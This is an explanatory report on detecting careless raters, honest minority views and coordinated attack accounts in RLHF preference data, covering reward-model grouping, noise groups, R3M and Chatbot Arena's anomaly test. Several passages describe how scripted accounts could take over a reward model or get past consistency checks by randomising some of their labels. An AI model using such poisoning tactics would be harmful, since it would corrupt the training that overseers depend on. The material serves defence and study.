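Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried group-specific reward models on 21 human raters from the same Reddit data. A single model for all raters gave the preferred summary the higher score in 52.1% of test comparisons. Separate models for two groups reached 53.2% and 52.7%.

These gains are small, and all three models did little better than guessing. The researchers call their work preliminary and report no repeated runs and no comparison with random groups. The pairs of raters they list as most similar changed when they described each rater with 16 numbers instead of 8, which suggests the groups may not be stable. Although they print an algorithm based on Park and colleagues' algorithm, they formed the groups from learned rater vectors, so the experiment doesn't test assignment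 by likelihood.

Raters may also combine several tastes. Li and colleagues describe each rater as a weighted mix of k shared vectors, which they learn together with the language model. They tested this on PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. An AI judge rated the resulting answers as good as or better than an ordinary model's in 62% of 76 cases with 10 shared vectors and 66% with 100, compared with 64% when each rater had their own vector. These differences amount to at most three answers, so they are weak evidence about which description is best. Using a mix also makes bad labels harder to find, because a careless rater may be described as a blend of ordinary tastes instead of standing out.

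### Why likelihood alone is not robust

In the basic method, every rater must join a group, even if no model explains their choices. Suppose a seventh rater joins the six in the example, labels 50 pairs by coin toss, and chooses the longer answer in 24 of them. The log-likelihood of these choices is −47.2 under the model at 0.8 and −44.4 under the one at 0.2. Both fits are poor, but the method puts the rater in the second group, and retraining moves that group's model from 0.20 to 0.27.

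Another problem is that labels contradicting a confident model can distort the grouping. When a model gives an answer a probability of 0.8, a label for that answer adds −0.22 to the log-likelihood and a label against it adds −1.61. At a probability of 0.99, a label against it adds −4.61. This penalty grows without limit as the model becomes more confident, whereas a label's pull on the scores during training is bounded. If a few raters contradict the models on clear-cut pairs, the highest total log-likelihood may come from giving them their own model and merging two honest groups, as happened with k-means and the distant rater at x.

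### Adding a coin-flip group

A simple remedy is to add a group that has no reward model and gives every label a probability of 0.5. In step 2, a rater joins this group if that probability fits their labels better than any of the k models does. In step 3, the analyst excludes those raters from all training, including any leak.

Suppose a rater has given 50 labels, and a reward model gives a probability of 0.8 to each label that agrees with it. If the rater agrees with the model on a labels, then

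log-likelihood = a ln 0.8 + (50 − a) ln 0.2

The log-likelihood under the reward model is −25.0 for 40 agreements, −45.8 for 25 and −66.6 for 10. Under coin flips it is 50 ln 0.5, or −34.7, whatever the rater chose. The two log-likelihoods are equal at about 33.05 agreements, so a rater needs at least 34 to stay assigned to the reward model.

At this threshold, a rater who tosses a coin on every pair has a 0.8% chance of staying in the group. An honest member who agrees with the model 80% of the time on average has a 1.4% chance of being moved to the coin-flip group. Partial carelessness is harder to detect. If such a member tosses a coin on half the pairs, the method moves them to the coin-flip group only 61% of the time.

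With 25 labels the threshold is 17 agreements, and both error rates rise to about 5%. Using several reward models lets more coin-tossers through, because a coin-tosser has several chances to match one. With five models whose predictions are unrelated, about 24% of coin-tossers with 25 labels would match at least one model well enough to stay.

The threshold also depends on how confident the model is. The table shows what happens with 50 labels if honest members truly agree with their group's model 80% of the time.

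| Probability the model gives an agreeing label | Agreements needed | Honest members removed | Coin-tossers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 28 | Almost none | 24% |
| 0.70 | 31 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 0.80 | 34 | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.90 | 37 | 11% | 0.05% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 42% | Almost none |

An overconfident model can therefore remove many honest raters. A model that has memorised its members' labels can instead make a group member who labels at random look consistent. An analyst can reduce both problems by holding out some of each rater's labels and using them to check the model's confidence and to assign the rater to a group.

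The labels also have to come from pairs with a clear difference between the answers. For telling an honest member from a rater who picks at random, one pair on which the model gives an answer a probability of 0.8 is as useful, on average, as about 38 pairs at 0.55. A weak reward model also makes each label less informative. If a model predicts its members' choices only 53% of the time, roughly the accuracy that Shashidhar and colleagues report, bringing both error rates down to 5% would take about 3,000 labels per rater.

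Raters can also end up in the coin-flip group for reasons other than carelessness. If a rater agrees with the model on only 10 of 50 labels, reversing the model's preferences would explain their labels well, with a log-likelihood of −25.0, so they are not answering at random. They may have misread the scale or have the opposite preferences. Honest raters may also be placed in this group because there are too few models to represent their preferences.

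### When coordinated raters take a model

The coin-flip group protects the models from isolated careless raters, but much less from coordinated raters. Suppose two sets of raters fit none of the existing reward models, and the analyst can add only one more. One set is 30 honest people who would each agree with a model of their shared taste on 40 of 50 labels. The other is nine accounts that follow a script, so a model could give each of their labels a probability of 0.99.

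Fitting a separate reward model to a group, instead of treating its labels as coin flips, would raise the log-likelihood by 9.6 for each rater in the honest minority and by 34.2 for each scripted account. The total gain is 289 for the 30 honest raters and 307 for the nine accounts, so the method would fit the model to the accounts and assign the honest raters to the coin-flip group. Adding another model would allow both groups to have one, but the analyst would still have to work out which group was honest.

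### Noise groups in statistics and surveys

Statisticians have long used similar groups for points that fit no cluster. According to *Robust improper maximum likelihood*, Banfield and Raftery added a "noise component" to a mixture of normal distributions in 1993. This component spread a uniform density over the smallest box that contained all the data. A distant outlier stretches the box and lowers the density everywhere inside it, so the noise component is less able to absorb other outliers.

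*Breakdown points for maximum likelihood estimators of location-scale mixtures* shows that even one added outlier can make a cluster break down when the number of clusters is fixed. A constant noise density that doesn't shrink as the data spread out gives better protection. *Consistency, breakdown robustness, and algorithms for robust improper maximum likelihood clustering* (2013) uses a small constant density in its clustering method to capture outliers and points in sparse regions.

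The coin-flip group has the same property, since each label adds −0.69 to its log-likelihood no matter what other raters do. But the breakdown results apply to numerical points, so they don't prove that a coin-flip group protects reward models trained on preference labels.

Health researchers have applied nearly the same method to people's choices. *Prognostic Information on Progression to Dementia* describes a survey analysis that sorted participants into groups with different preferences, plus a "garbage class" whose preference weights the researchers fixed at zero. They removed anyone with more than a 50% chance of belonging to that class. In the example with 50 labels, if the coin-flip group and a single reward model start out equally likely, this rule gives the same threshold as before, because a rater with 33 agreements has a 52% chance of belonging to the coin-flip group and one with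 34 has a 21% chance.

Fixing the weights prevents the noise group from learning its own preferences. *Did a bot eat your homework?* fitted two groups to an online survey about medical treatments and let the weights vary in both. One group's estimates were very uncertain and included an apparent preference for nerve damage from the treatment, which suggested low-quality answers. Preferences between chatbot answers rarely contain such an obvious sign. If a freely fitted group of careless raters seemed to prefer short answers, an analyst could easily mistake it for an honest minority.

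## Turning clusters into flags on raters and labels

After grouping raters, an analyst still has to decide how poor a fit must be to warrant a closer look. This requires two scores, one for how far a rater is from the centre of their group and one for how well each of the rater's labels matches the group's preferences.

### Scoring a rater

Raw distance from the nearest centre is a poor guide because some groups are more diverse than others. The score therefore compares a rater with the other members of the same cluster:

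score = (d − median distance in the cluster) / MAD

Here d is the rater's distance from the centre. The MAD, or median absolute deviation, measures spread. It is the median of the absolute gaps between each member's distance and the median distance, multiplied by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. Rousseeuw and Hubert use 2.5 as a typical cut-off.

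Suppose nine raters have Hamming distances of 0.27, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31, 0.32, 0.34, 0.36, 0.50 and 0.68 from the medoid of their cluster. The median is 0.32 and the MAD is 0.044. The rater at 0.50, who may be answering at random, scores 4.0, and the one at 0.68, who may have reversed the scale, scores 8.1. With the mean (0.37) and standard deviation (0.13) instead, they would score 0.9 and 2.3, so neither would reach the cutoff of 2.5. This is the masking effect described earlier, which the median and MAD largely avoid.

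The same distance can produce different scores in different clusters. A rater at a distance of 0.45 scores 4.3 in a cluster with a median of 0.32 and a MAD of 0.03, but only 1.4 in one with a median of 0.38 and a MAD of 0.05.

The formula can fail in small clusters. In the earlier seven-rater example, the upper group has weights of 11, 12, 13 and 30. The other three are at distances of 1, 1 and 18 from the medoid, 12, so the MAD is 0 and the score is undefined. Sharing one spread across several small clusters avoids this.

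A cut-off of 2.5 can also flag more honest raters than expected. It would flag 0.6% of honest raters if their distances followed a normal distribution, but distances can't be negative and often have a long upper tail. With a single normally distributed feature, 3.1% of honest raters would exceed the cut-off, or about 200 in a pool of 6,400 instead of 40. An analyst can correct for this by simulating honest raters and setting the cut-off from their scores.

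Finally, a coordinated group with its own centre gets low scores because its members lie close to one another. Finding such groups requires checking whole clusters, which the next section covers.

### Raters with few labels

A like-minded rater whose true distance from the medoid is 0.32 has a 7% chance of appearing at 0.50 or further after 20 shared pairs. After 500 shared pairs, the chance is negligible. The score should therefore allow for sampling error:

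adjusted score = (d − d₀) / √(s² + d₀(1 − d₀)/n)

In this formula, d₀ is the cluster's median distance, s is the spread among raters with long records, and n is the number of pairs the rater shares with the medoid. With d₀ = 0.32 and s = 0.044, a rater at distance 0.50 scores 1.6 after 20 shared pairs and 3.7 after 500. The score passes the threshold of 2.5 only after about 68 shared pairs, so a new rater can give dozens of random labels before being flagged. In a project that averages 25 labels per rater, most careless raters would never reach the threshold.

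Comparing each rater with their group's reward model instead of the group's medoid lets the analyst use all of that rater's labels. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that leaderboards compare each user's overall ranking of the chatbots with other users' rankings. People who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which chatbot is better overall.

### Scoring a label

The natural score for a label is its reward margin under the reward model of the rater's group. If there is no such model, the analyst can use the share of the group's other members who chose the same answer.

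Using the whole pool instead would penalise minorities. Suppose 900 raters belong to a group in which 90% prefer answer A, and 100 belong to a group in which 90% prefer B. Across the pool, 82% prefer A, so a model that matched the pool would give a label for B a margin of −1.52, while a model of the minority group would give it a margin of 2.20.

Label scores are needed because even good raters sometimes give bad labels. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a platform where researchers vote between AI answers to scientific questions. When trained researchers judged the same answers again at least two weeks later, they repeated their original vote 94% of the time. The platform's developers also reviewed votes from the wider scientific community. Of the 133 votes they felt able to judge, they considered 12 (9%) wrong and another 23 (17%) acceptable but debatable.

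How suspicious a contradictory label is depends on both the rater and the pair. Suppose a rater records the opposite of their judgment on a share e of labels, and a share g of the group would choose the other answer. If the rater otherwise shares the group's taste, then

chance that the label is a slip = e·g / (e·g + (1 − e)(1 − g))

| Rater's slip rate | 60% of the group would choose the other answer | 90% would | 98% would |
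|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 33% |
| 5% | 7% | 32% | 72% |
| 20% | 27% | 69% | 92% |

A label that contradicts the group is probably honest if the pair is close, even when the rater is unreliable, but if 98% of the group agree, it is probably a slip unless the rater is very careful. The rater's record should therefore affect how readily an analyst flags their labels. But this method is best at finding errors on clear-cut pairs, where Wu's experiment suggests errors do the least harm.

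### R3M: an offset for each comparison

R3M (robust reward modelling for RLHF) builds label flags into the training of the reward model. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a separate offset δ to the reward margin m of each comparison:

P(label) = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + δ))

An offset makes a contradictory label more probable, so the reward model needs to change less to accommodate it. To prevent every label from getting one, the method charges for its size:

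loss = −ln P(label) + λ|δ|

Raising δ slightly from zero lowers the first term at a rate of 1 − P(label) and raises the second at a rate of λ. An offset therefore helps only if 1 − P(label) is greater than λ. With λ = 0.8, the model must give the label a probability below 0.2, which corresponds to a margin below ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. The offset then grows until the probability reaches 0.2. For any penalty between 0 and 1, the best offset is

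δ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − m, 0)

This matches Bukharin and colleagues' formula. Training alternates between calculating the offsets and updating the reward model, and adds almost no computation. A label with a margin of −5.86, like the one ranking "That's a tough one" above study advice, would get an offset of 4.47.

The offset reduces a label's influence but doesn't remove it. It lowers that label's pull on the score difference from 0.997 to 0.8. The strongest pull any label can have is λ.

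The cut-off is −1.10 at a penalty of 0.75 and −1.73 at 0.85. At penalties below 0.5 it is positive, so even some labels that agree with the model get an offset, and having one is not a sign of a bad label.

R3M would flag honest labels even with a perfect reward model. Suppose 1,000 raters each label a pair on which people choose one answer 90% of the time. About 100 raters will honestly prefer the other answer, and their labels will each have a margin of −2.20, below the −1.39 cutoff. If raters also mistakenly choose the answer they didn't prefer on 5% of labels, R3M flags about 140 labels, of which only 45 are mistakes.

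### Evidence for R3M

Bukharin and colleagues prove a limit on the error in the learned rewards. They assume a fixed, finite set of prompts and answers, bounded rewards, and true offsets that are zero for all but s of the n labels and never exceed a fixed size. The limit is proportional to

(4s + C·K) / n

where K is the number of possible combinations of prompt and answer, and C is a constant. The limit falls towards zero as data accumulate only if bad labels become an ever smaller share of the total. If 10% of labels are always bad, it never falls below a fixed level.

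The proof also uses a penalty of 1/n on a loss averaged over n labels, which is the same as λ = 1 in the formula for a single label. At that value the cut-off is minus infinity, so no label gets an offset. The theorem therefore covers ordinary reward training and does not show that R3M's flags find bad labels.

The experiments are more informative. In simulations, the researchers trained robots on three tasks with labels based on the true reward. They distorted the labels in three ways:

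- random choices, mostly on close pairs
- judgments based mainly on the end of each clip
- flips on the pairs with the largest true difference

Each distortion had three strengths, giving 27 settings with ten runs each. In all but one setting, robots trained with R3M did better on average than those trained with the ordinary loss, although the results overlapped. Labels with a positive offset were much more likely to be corrupted than the rest.

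But R3M still performed poorly on badly corrupted data. When the researchers flipped the labels on the clearest 25% of pairs, it achieved 16% to 26% of the performance possible with the true reward, compared with 8% to 21% for ordinary training. They also chose the penalty by how well the trained robots performed, which requires knowing the true reward. In 15 of the 27 settings, the chosen penalty was below 0.5, so offsets there didn't necessarily mark contradicted labels.

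The researchers also added R3M to direct preference optimisation and trained Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, on two human-labelled datasets. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the model's answers against those it gave before preference training. On HH-RLHF dialogues, the win rate was 64.1% with R3M and 59.9% without it. On summaries of Reddit posts, it was 62.1% with R3M and 57.7% without it. Each test used 800 prompts, so each gain amounts to about 35 more wins.

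R3M flagged 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Claude 3 agreed less often with the flagged labels than with the others, which supports the flags but doesn't prove that those labels were wrong. The low rate for dialogues is weak evidence of how many errors the data contain, since other measures mentioned earlier cast doubt on between a quarter and 39% of HH-RLHF. The share of labels flagged depends heavily on the cut-off and on the scale of the margins, which varies with the training method and its settings.

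R3M doesn't use the rater's identity, so on pooled data it could flag the minority's label for B in the earlier example, where the margin was −1.52. Fitting it separately within each group should reduce this problem, but small groups may have too few labels for a reliable reward model.

### Chatbot Arena's test of users

Chatbot Arena flags users by comparing their votes with past votes on the same pair of chatbots. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, calculate a p-value for each vote:

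p = (1 + past votes at least as high as this one) / (1 + all past votes on the pair)

When only two votes are possible, a vote for the second chatbot in the pair counts as 1 and a vote for the first as 0. If 199 of 999 past votes favoured the second chatbot, another vote for it gets p = 0.20. A low p means few earlier users voted this way.

Fisher's method combines the p-values of a user's first j votes into one number:

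M = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_j)

The test flags the user if M exceeds a limit from the chi-squared distribution with 2j degrees of freedom. It checks users at five randomly chosen points between their first and hundredth votes, so they can't time their behaviour to avoid being flagged. Each check uses one fifth of the significance level (the accepted risk of flagging someone who votes like everyone else).

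Suppose the significance level is 0.1 and every vote a user casts has p = 0.20. After 10 votes, M is 32.2, below the limit of 35.0, so the user passes. After 20 votes, M is 64.4, above the limit of 60.4, so the test flags them.

Chiang and colleagues prove that each p-value is valid if the user's vote is exchangeable with past votes, meaning that the order of the votes does not affect their probability. An honest user who asks about only one topic can break this assumption. In a small test with 30 prompts per topic and an AI judge, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python but only 53% of prompts about films. Someone who asks only about films may therefore vote for Llama 2 much more often than past users did.

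The test is also poor at finding people who vote at random. With two possible votes, the printed formula gives p = 1 to every vote for the first chatbot, so those votes add nothing to M. Suppose a user votes by coin toss on 100 pairs where only 10% of past votes favoured the second chatbot. M would average 230, but the limit is about 243, so a check after those votes would catch the user only 31% of the time. The coin-flip group from the previous section would separate these users far better, because an honest user would choose the first chatbot about 90 times and a coin-tosser about 50 times.

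Most users also vote too rarely for the test to work. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. If the five checkpoints are equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 100, a user with three votes has only a 14% chance of being checked.

*SciArena* (Zhao et al.) uses the same test and counts votes from the public only if the user passes it. Its first 102 researchers gave about 200 votes each, which makes scoring individual raters much more practical. Chatbot Arena combines the test with bot protection and limits on how fast users can vote, and was adding a login requirement, according to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025).

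### How accurate the test was

Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 50 users. They picked 25 whose prompts were meaningless or highly repetitive, such as "hi" typed 100 times, and 25 with normal prompts and at least 50 votes.

| Significance level | Anomalous users flagged | Normal users flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 93% |
| 0.3 | 21 of 25 | 8 of 25 | 72% |

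The paper reports a true positive rate of 90%, which appears to be the share of flags that were correct, since 13 of the 14 flags at the stricter level were correct. The term normally means the share of anomalous users that a test flags, which was 52% at the stricter level and 84% at the looser one.

That share depends on how common anomalous users are, and they made up half of this sample. If 50 raters in a pool of 1,000 were anomalous, the test at the stricter level would flag 52% of them, or 26 raters, and 4% of the other 950, or 38 raters. Only 41% of the 64 flags would be correct, and the test would miss 24 anomalous raters. Most flags would be correct only if more than about 7% of the pool were anomalous.

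These estimates are rough because the sample was small. One false flag among 25 normal users is compatible with a true rate between 0.1% and 20%, which would mean between one and 193 false flags in the pool. The anomalous users in the sample were also obvious cases, so the test may miss a larger share of anomalous users who behave normally most of the time.

### Setting the threshold

A looser threshold finds more anomalous raters but requires more reviews. The table continues the example of 1,000 raters and assumes that every review is correct.

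| Who gets a review | Reviews | Anomalous raters found | Extra reviews for each extra rater found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters flagged at 0.1 | 64 | 26 | 2.5 |
| Raters flagged at 0.3 | 346 | 42 | 18 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 50 | 82 |

Moving from the stricter level to the looser one is worthwhile only if missing an anomalous rater costs more than about 18 reviews. In general, a rater deserves a review if

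chance that the rater is bad > cost of a review / cost of missing a bad rater

A proper review is slow. The experts who checked Chatbot Arena votes spent three to five minutes on each, including fact-checking. At that speed, checking the 100 or more labels usually needed to identify a careless rater takes at least five hours. At the looser level, finding each extra anomalous rater would take about 90 hours.

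If a flag leads straight to removal, the cost of losing an honest rater matters instead:

chance that the rater is bad > cost of losing an honest rater / (cost of losing an honest rater + cost of keeping a bad one)

When the two harms are equal, the chance must exceed 50%. It is only 41% in the example, so removing everyone the test flags would do more harm than good.

The same reasoning applies to labels. HH-RLHF has about 170,000 comparisons. Reviewing the 1.2% that R3M flagged would take roughly 100 to 170 hours, while reviewing every comparison with a negative margin, about a quarter of the data, would take 2,100 to 3,500 hours. Because a single label has little influence, it makes sense to review the worst-fitting labels first and stop when too few of them are wrong.

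All these rules require an estimate of how likely a flag is to be right, and an analyst can't take that estimate from another project. The best way to get it is to have experts check a random sample from each range of scores, including raters and labels with no flag. Without the unflagged ones, the analyst can't tell how many bad labels the threshold misses.

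## Telling a minority view from a coordinated attack

An analyst who finds an unusual cluster has to decide whether it contains honest people with a minority taste or accounts that work together.

### Two raters who agree with each other

We add two raters, with weights for answer length of 60 and 61, to the six ordinary raters from the earlier example, whose weights are 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13. The table shows the k-means solutions with the smallest sum of squared distances for different numbers of clusters and trimmed raters.

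| Clusters | Raters trimmed | Lowest total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 154.5 | The pair has its own centre and the real groups merge |
| 2 | 1 | 111.3 | The same, and the honest rater at 1 or 13 is left out |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | Two real groups, with the pair left out |
| 3 | 0 | 4.5 | Two real groups and the pair as a third cluster |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | Three clusters, with an honest rater from the edge of a group left out |

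With two clusters, trimming too few raters again fails to protect the real groups. The analyst can recover them by trimming two raters or allowing a third cluster. The totals, 4 and 4.5, are too close to justify preferring one description to the other.

Neither total depends on whether the two raters are honest. Two honest people who love very long answers could have weights of 60 and 61, and so could two accounts run by a developer whose chatbot writes long answers.

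How closely a cluster's members agree is a partial clue. Suppose nine honest raters each independently follow a shared taste on 80% of pairs and choose the opposite on the rest. All nine would agree on a given pair only 13% of the time, and practically never on 20 pairs in a row. Nine accounts following one script would agree every time. But attackers can hide this by having each account choose at random on 40% of pairs, so that it matches the script on 80%. This reduces the average effect of each label to 60% of what it was, so they would need 15 accounts to have the same effect as nine. Checking for close agreement therefore forces attackers who expect the check to use more accounts, but it catches only those who don't expect it.

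### Several candidate answers instead of one

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, studied what a method can learn when honest data may be a minority. In their setting, a share α of n points are independent draws from the distribution of interest. The rest can be anything, including points chosen by an adversary who has seen the honest ones. If α is one half, the fake points can copy the honest ones except for a shift in their centre, and no method can tell which half is real.

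They therefore ask for a short list of answers, of which at least one must be nearly right. This is called list-decodable learning. To estimate a centre, their method returns

number of candidates ≤ C₁ / α

error of the best candidate ≤ C₂ σ √(ln(2/α) / α)

Here σ is an upper bound on the standard deviation of the honest points in every direction, and C₁ and C₂ are unspecified constants. The result requires n to be at least d/α, where d is the number of features, and it holds with a probability that quickly approaches 1 as the number of honest points grows. If at least 51% of the points are honest, one candidate is enough.

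The guarantee is possible because fake points barely move the estimate if they are near the honest ones and form their own cluster if they are far away. The method gives that cluster a separate candidate.

The theorem's error bound is much looser for small groups. The factor √(ln(2/α)/α) is 1.7 when half the points are honest, 5.5 when 10% are, and 9.9 when 4% are. With 20 features and 4% honest points, the theorem also requires at least 500 raters. Since σ includes the noise in each rater's fitted weights, having few labels per rater loosens the bound further.

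A better algorithm can't remove most of these limits. According to Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, any method needs a sample size at least proportional to d/α and a list length at least proportional to 1/α, and its error will be at least proportional to σ/√α. Their paper mainly contributes a faster algorithm.

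A list suits data with several honest groups because the method cannot determine which group the analyst cares about. The list must therefore contain a candidate near the centre of every well-behaved group that makes up at least a share α of the points. For the eight raters, α = 1/4 would call for candidates near 2, 12 and 60.5. (Eight raters are too few for the theorem, but the principle is the same.) The list keeps a minority of that size from being merged into the majority, but it also includes a candidate for an equally large group of attackers.

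Attackers can also make their data resemble a minority's. Charikar and colleagues point out that an adversary could build a fake cluster very close to a real one. A method must then either combine the two or risk splitting the real cluster.

### When attackers outnumber a small group

Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*, asked how long the list must be if the analyst wants to find every honest group, including those smaller than the attack. They describe the data as k honest groups with shares w₁ to w_k, plus a share ε of outliers. In the worst case,

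length of list ≥ k + ε / (smallest w)

Outliers can imitate the smallest honest group several times over. Suppose there are seven honest groups, the smallest makes up 2% of the pool, and outliers make up 12%. The outliers can form six fake groups of 2% each, indistinguishable from the smallest honest one. The list of candidate groups then needs 13 entries, and an analyst who insists on seven may drop an honest group and keep a fake one.

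Their algorithm comes close to this minimum. It returns at most k + C·ε/w_low candidates, where w_low is the smallest share that the analyst wants to protect and C is a constant. The analyst doesn't need to know the actual group sizes or the share of outliers. Older list methods treat every other group as outliers, so the length of their list is proportional to 1/w_low, which is 50 in the example before multiplying by a constant.

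The algorithm starts with a long list of rough centres. It draws two balls around each centre, one with three times the radius of the other. If the larger ball holds at most twice as many points as the smaller one, the points probably form a separate group. The algorithm sets aside the larger ball's points as a subset and removes the smaller ball's points from the data. It then searches each subset for centres, trying different guesses for the share of honest points and keeping only centres with enough points nearby.

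The guarantee holds only if the honest groups are far enough apart. If each group follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the distances between their centres must be at least proportional to √ln(1/w_low). The amount of data required also rises steeply as the smallest group shrinks, because the number of features is raised to a power that depends on w_low.

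Dmitriev and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 100 features, 12% outliers and seven groups that each made up between 2% and 30% of the points. It clearly outperformed an older list method and matched or outperformed k-means, a robust version of k-means and DBSCAN. They call these experiments preliminary, and none involved raters, whose tastes may overlap more than the simulated groups did.

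The formula is still useful for planning a review. Suppose an analyst has a pool of 6,400 raters, wants to protect groups of 128, and fears that up to 768 accounts are coordinated. The analyst should expect to inspect six more clusters than there are honest groups.

### Choosing from the list with trusted ratings

Charikar and colleagues also considered adding a few verified points, known to come from the distribution of interest. The number needed to choose among m candidates grows only with the logarithm of m, so doubling the list of candidates adds a fixed number of points. For example, suppose two candidate groups give opposite answers on certain pairs, and a trusted rater agrees with the right group 80% of the time. The majority of the rater's answers on nine such pairs would favour the wrong group only 2% of the time.

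Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, applied the idea to crowdsourcing. At least a share α of the raters are reliable, which means that they rank items roughly as the project's manager would and make independent errors. The others may collude, with full knowledge of how reliable raters behave. Each rater scores a random selection of items, the manager scores a few, and the goal is to find the best share β of the items. If there are as many items as raters, the method comes within ε of the best possible average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 99% probability when

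ratings per rater ≥ C₁ / (β α³ ε⁴)

manager's ratings ≥ C₂ ln(1/(αβε)) / (β ε²)

Neither number depends on the size of the pool. Because raters share so few items, the method estimates each rater's favourites by assuming that a few patterns explain most of the ratings. It then keeps the raters whose estimated favourites best match the manager's scores. At most 1/α separate clusters can be as large as the reliable one, so even a little checking by hand helps a lot.

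If fewer than half the raters are reliable, the manager's ratings are needed to identify the reliable ones. Attackers could copy the reliable raters' behaviour but shuffle the items, which would give the two sets of ratings the same structure. The manager should also rate last, so that attackers can't adapt to those ratings.

Taken at face value, the formulas require far more ratings from each rater than most projects could collect. With α and β at 0.5 and ε at 0.2, they give 10,000 ratings per rater and 150 by the manager, leaving out constant factors. Steinhardt and colleagues say the first number is probably higher than necessary, while the second is close to the minimum. The theorem covers scores for single items, so applying it to pairwise preference labels is an inference.

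A more serious difficulty is that raters count as reliable only if they rank items as the manager does. An honest minority with a different taste fails this test just as attackers do. Trusted ratings therefore identify the group that shares the manager's judgment, which may not be the only honest group. To protect a minority, a project would need trusted people who hold the minority's view, such as verified members of the community the cluster seems to represent.

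### Different readings and shared working conditions

Besides honest taste and collusion, different readings of the instructions can cause an unusual cluster. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Raters who share one of these readings can form a tight cluster even if they want the same things from a chatbot as everyone else. In that case, the project should clarify the instructions.

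Working conditions could have a similar effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained strain may change what raters reward. Their hypothesis is that distressed raters come to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation, mainly on prompts about distress, crisis or loneliness. If a share f of the labels come from raters in this state, and the state raises the chance of choosing a certain answer by δ, then

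observed preference = usual preference + f·δ

If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, which adds 0.12 to the fitted score difference. Collecting more labels in the same way doesn't remove this shift.

Shared conditions also make raters less independent. For groups of n raters whose answers have a correlation of ρ within the group, the number of raters must be divided by

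1 + (n − 1)ρ

to find how many independent opinions they represent. In the paper's example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 count as only about 48.

These figures are illustrative, and there is no direct evidence yet that strain changes preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk rely on published reports that are mostly about content moderators. They propose an audit to check for labels that drift during a session, raters who shift together when instructions or policies change, and changes confined to sensitive topics. The hypothesis would lose support if label patterns stayed stable after accounting for topic, model version and instructions. Checking for drift within sessions requires timestamps and rater identifiers, and directly testing how exposure to upsetting material affects raters requires records that companies keep private.

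Cluster analysis can wrongly flag honest raters as attackers. Raters who work the same shift for one vendor could share a network address and a schedule, and their preferences could drift in the same way, so they would look much like coordinated accounts.

### What each cause would look like

The table lists what a reviewer might expect from each cause. The entries are inferences from how the causes work, and their reliability on preference data is unknown.

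| Check | Honest minority | Coordinated accounts | Careless raters | Strained raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pairs | Mostly the same choice | The same choice, perhaps every time | Close to chance | Choices that change with time on shift |
| Trusted pairs with a plain error in one answer | Mostly correct | Correct away from the target | Often wrong | Mostly correct |
| Where they differ from others | Wherever their taste matters | One product, chatbot or topic | Everywhere | Sensitive topics |
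| Timing | Ordinary | Bursts or parallel activity | Often very fast | Drift within sessions |
| Stated reasons | Specific and varied | Repetitive or poorly matched to the answers | Vague or missing | Specific, with more weight on comfort |

If trusted pairs test only general quality, attackers can answer them honestly and save their bad labels for the target. Some trusted pairs should therefore cover the suspected target, and the wrong answer in those pairs should contain an error that people would recognise whatever their taste. Steinhardt and colleagues warn that questions with known answers may fail when raters collude, because the raters can share what they learn about the test.

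### Repeated items

Showing raters some pairs a second time tests whether they have a stable view. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. This requires about 190 to 400 labels from each person, but a large project may average only 25.

Pooling the repeats across a suspicious cluster makes the test feasible. If 8% of labels are repeats, twenty raters with 25 labels each would provide 40. If they repeat their choices 68% of the time, as participants did in the small test described earlier, about 27 will match. Raters choosing at random would average 20 matches and get 27 or more only about 2% of the time. A script could match on all 40, so consistency helps rule out carelessness but not collusion.

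Ordinary raters are also commonly inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues measured this in two datasets where people gave scores on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, they looked for cases where one person had scored nearly identical prompts and answers. In PluriHarms, where 100 people judged how harmful prompts were, they compared each person's scores on seven pairs of similar prompts. They counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent.

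By this measure, 36% of the 673 comparisons in PluriHarms were inconsistent. Some of these differences were reasonable, because in four of the seven pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. In the other three pairs, which made the same request in different words, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

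The rate of inconsistent comparisons in PRISM is unclear. The main results list 136 out of 683, or 20%, but the appendix gives 24,138 out of 43,933, or 55%, at the same similarity threshold. In one striking case, a person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

In the study, the distribution of inconsistency had no separate peak of bad raters. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. A cluster with low consistency may therefore contain ordinary people who had no settled opinion on the questions they were asked.

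### What filtering inconsistent raters removed

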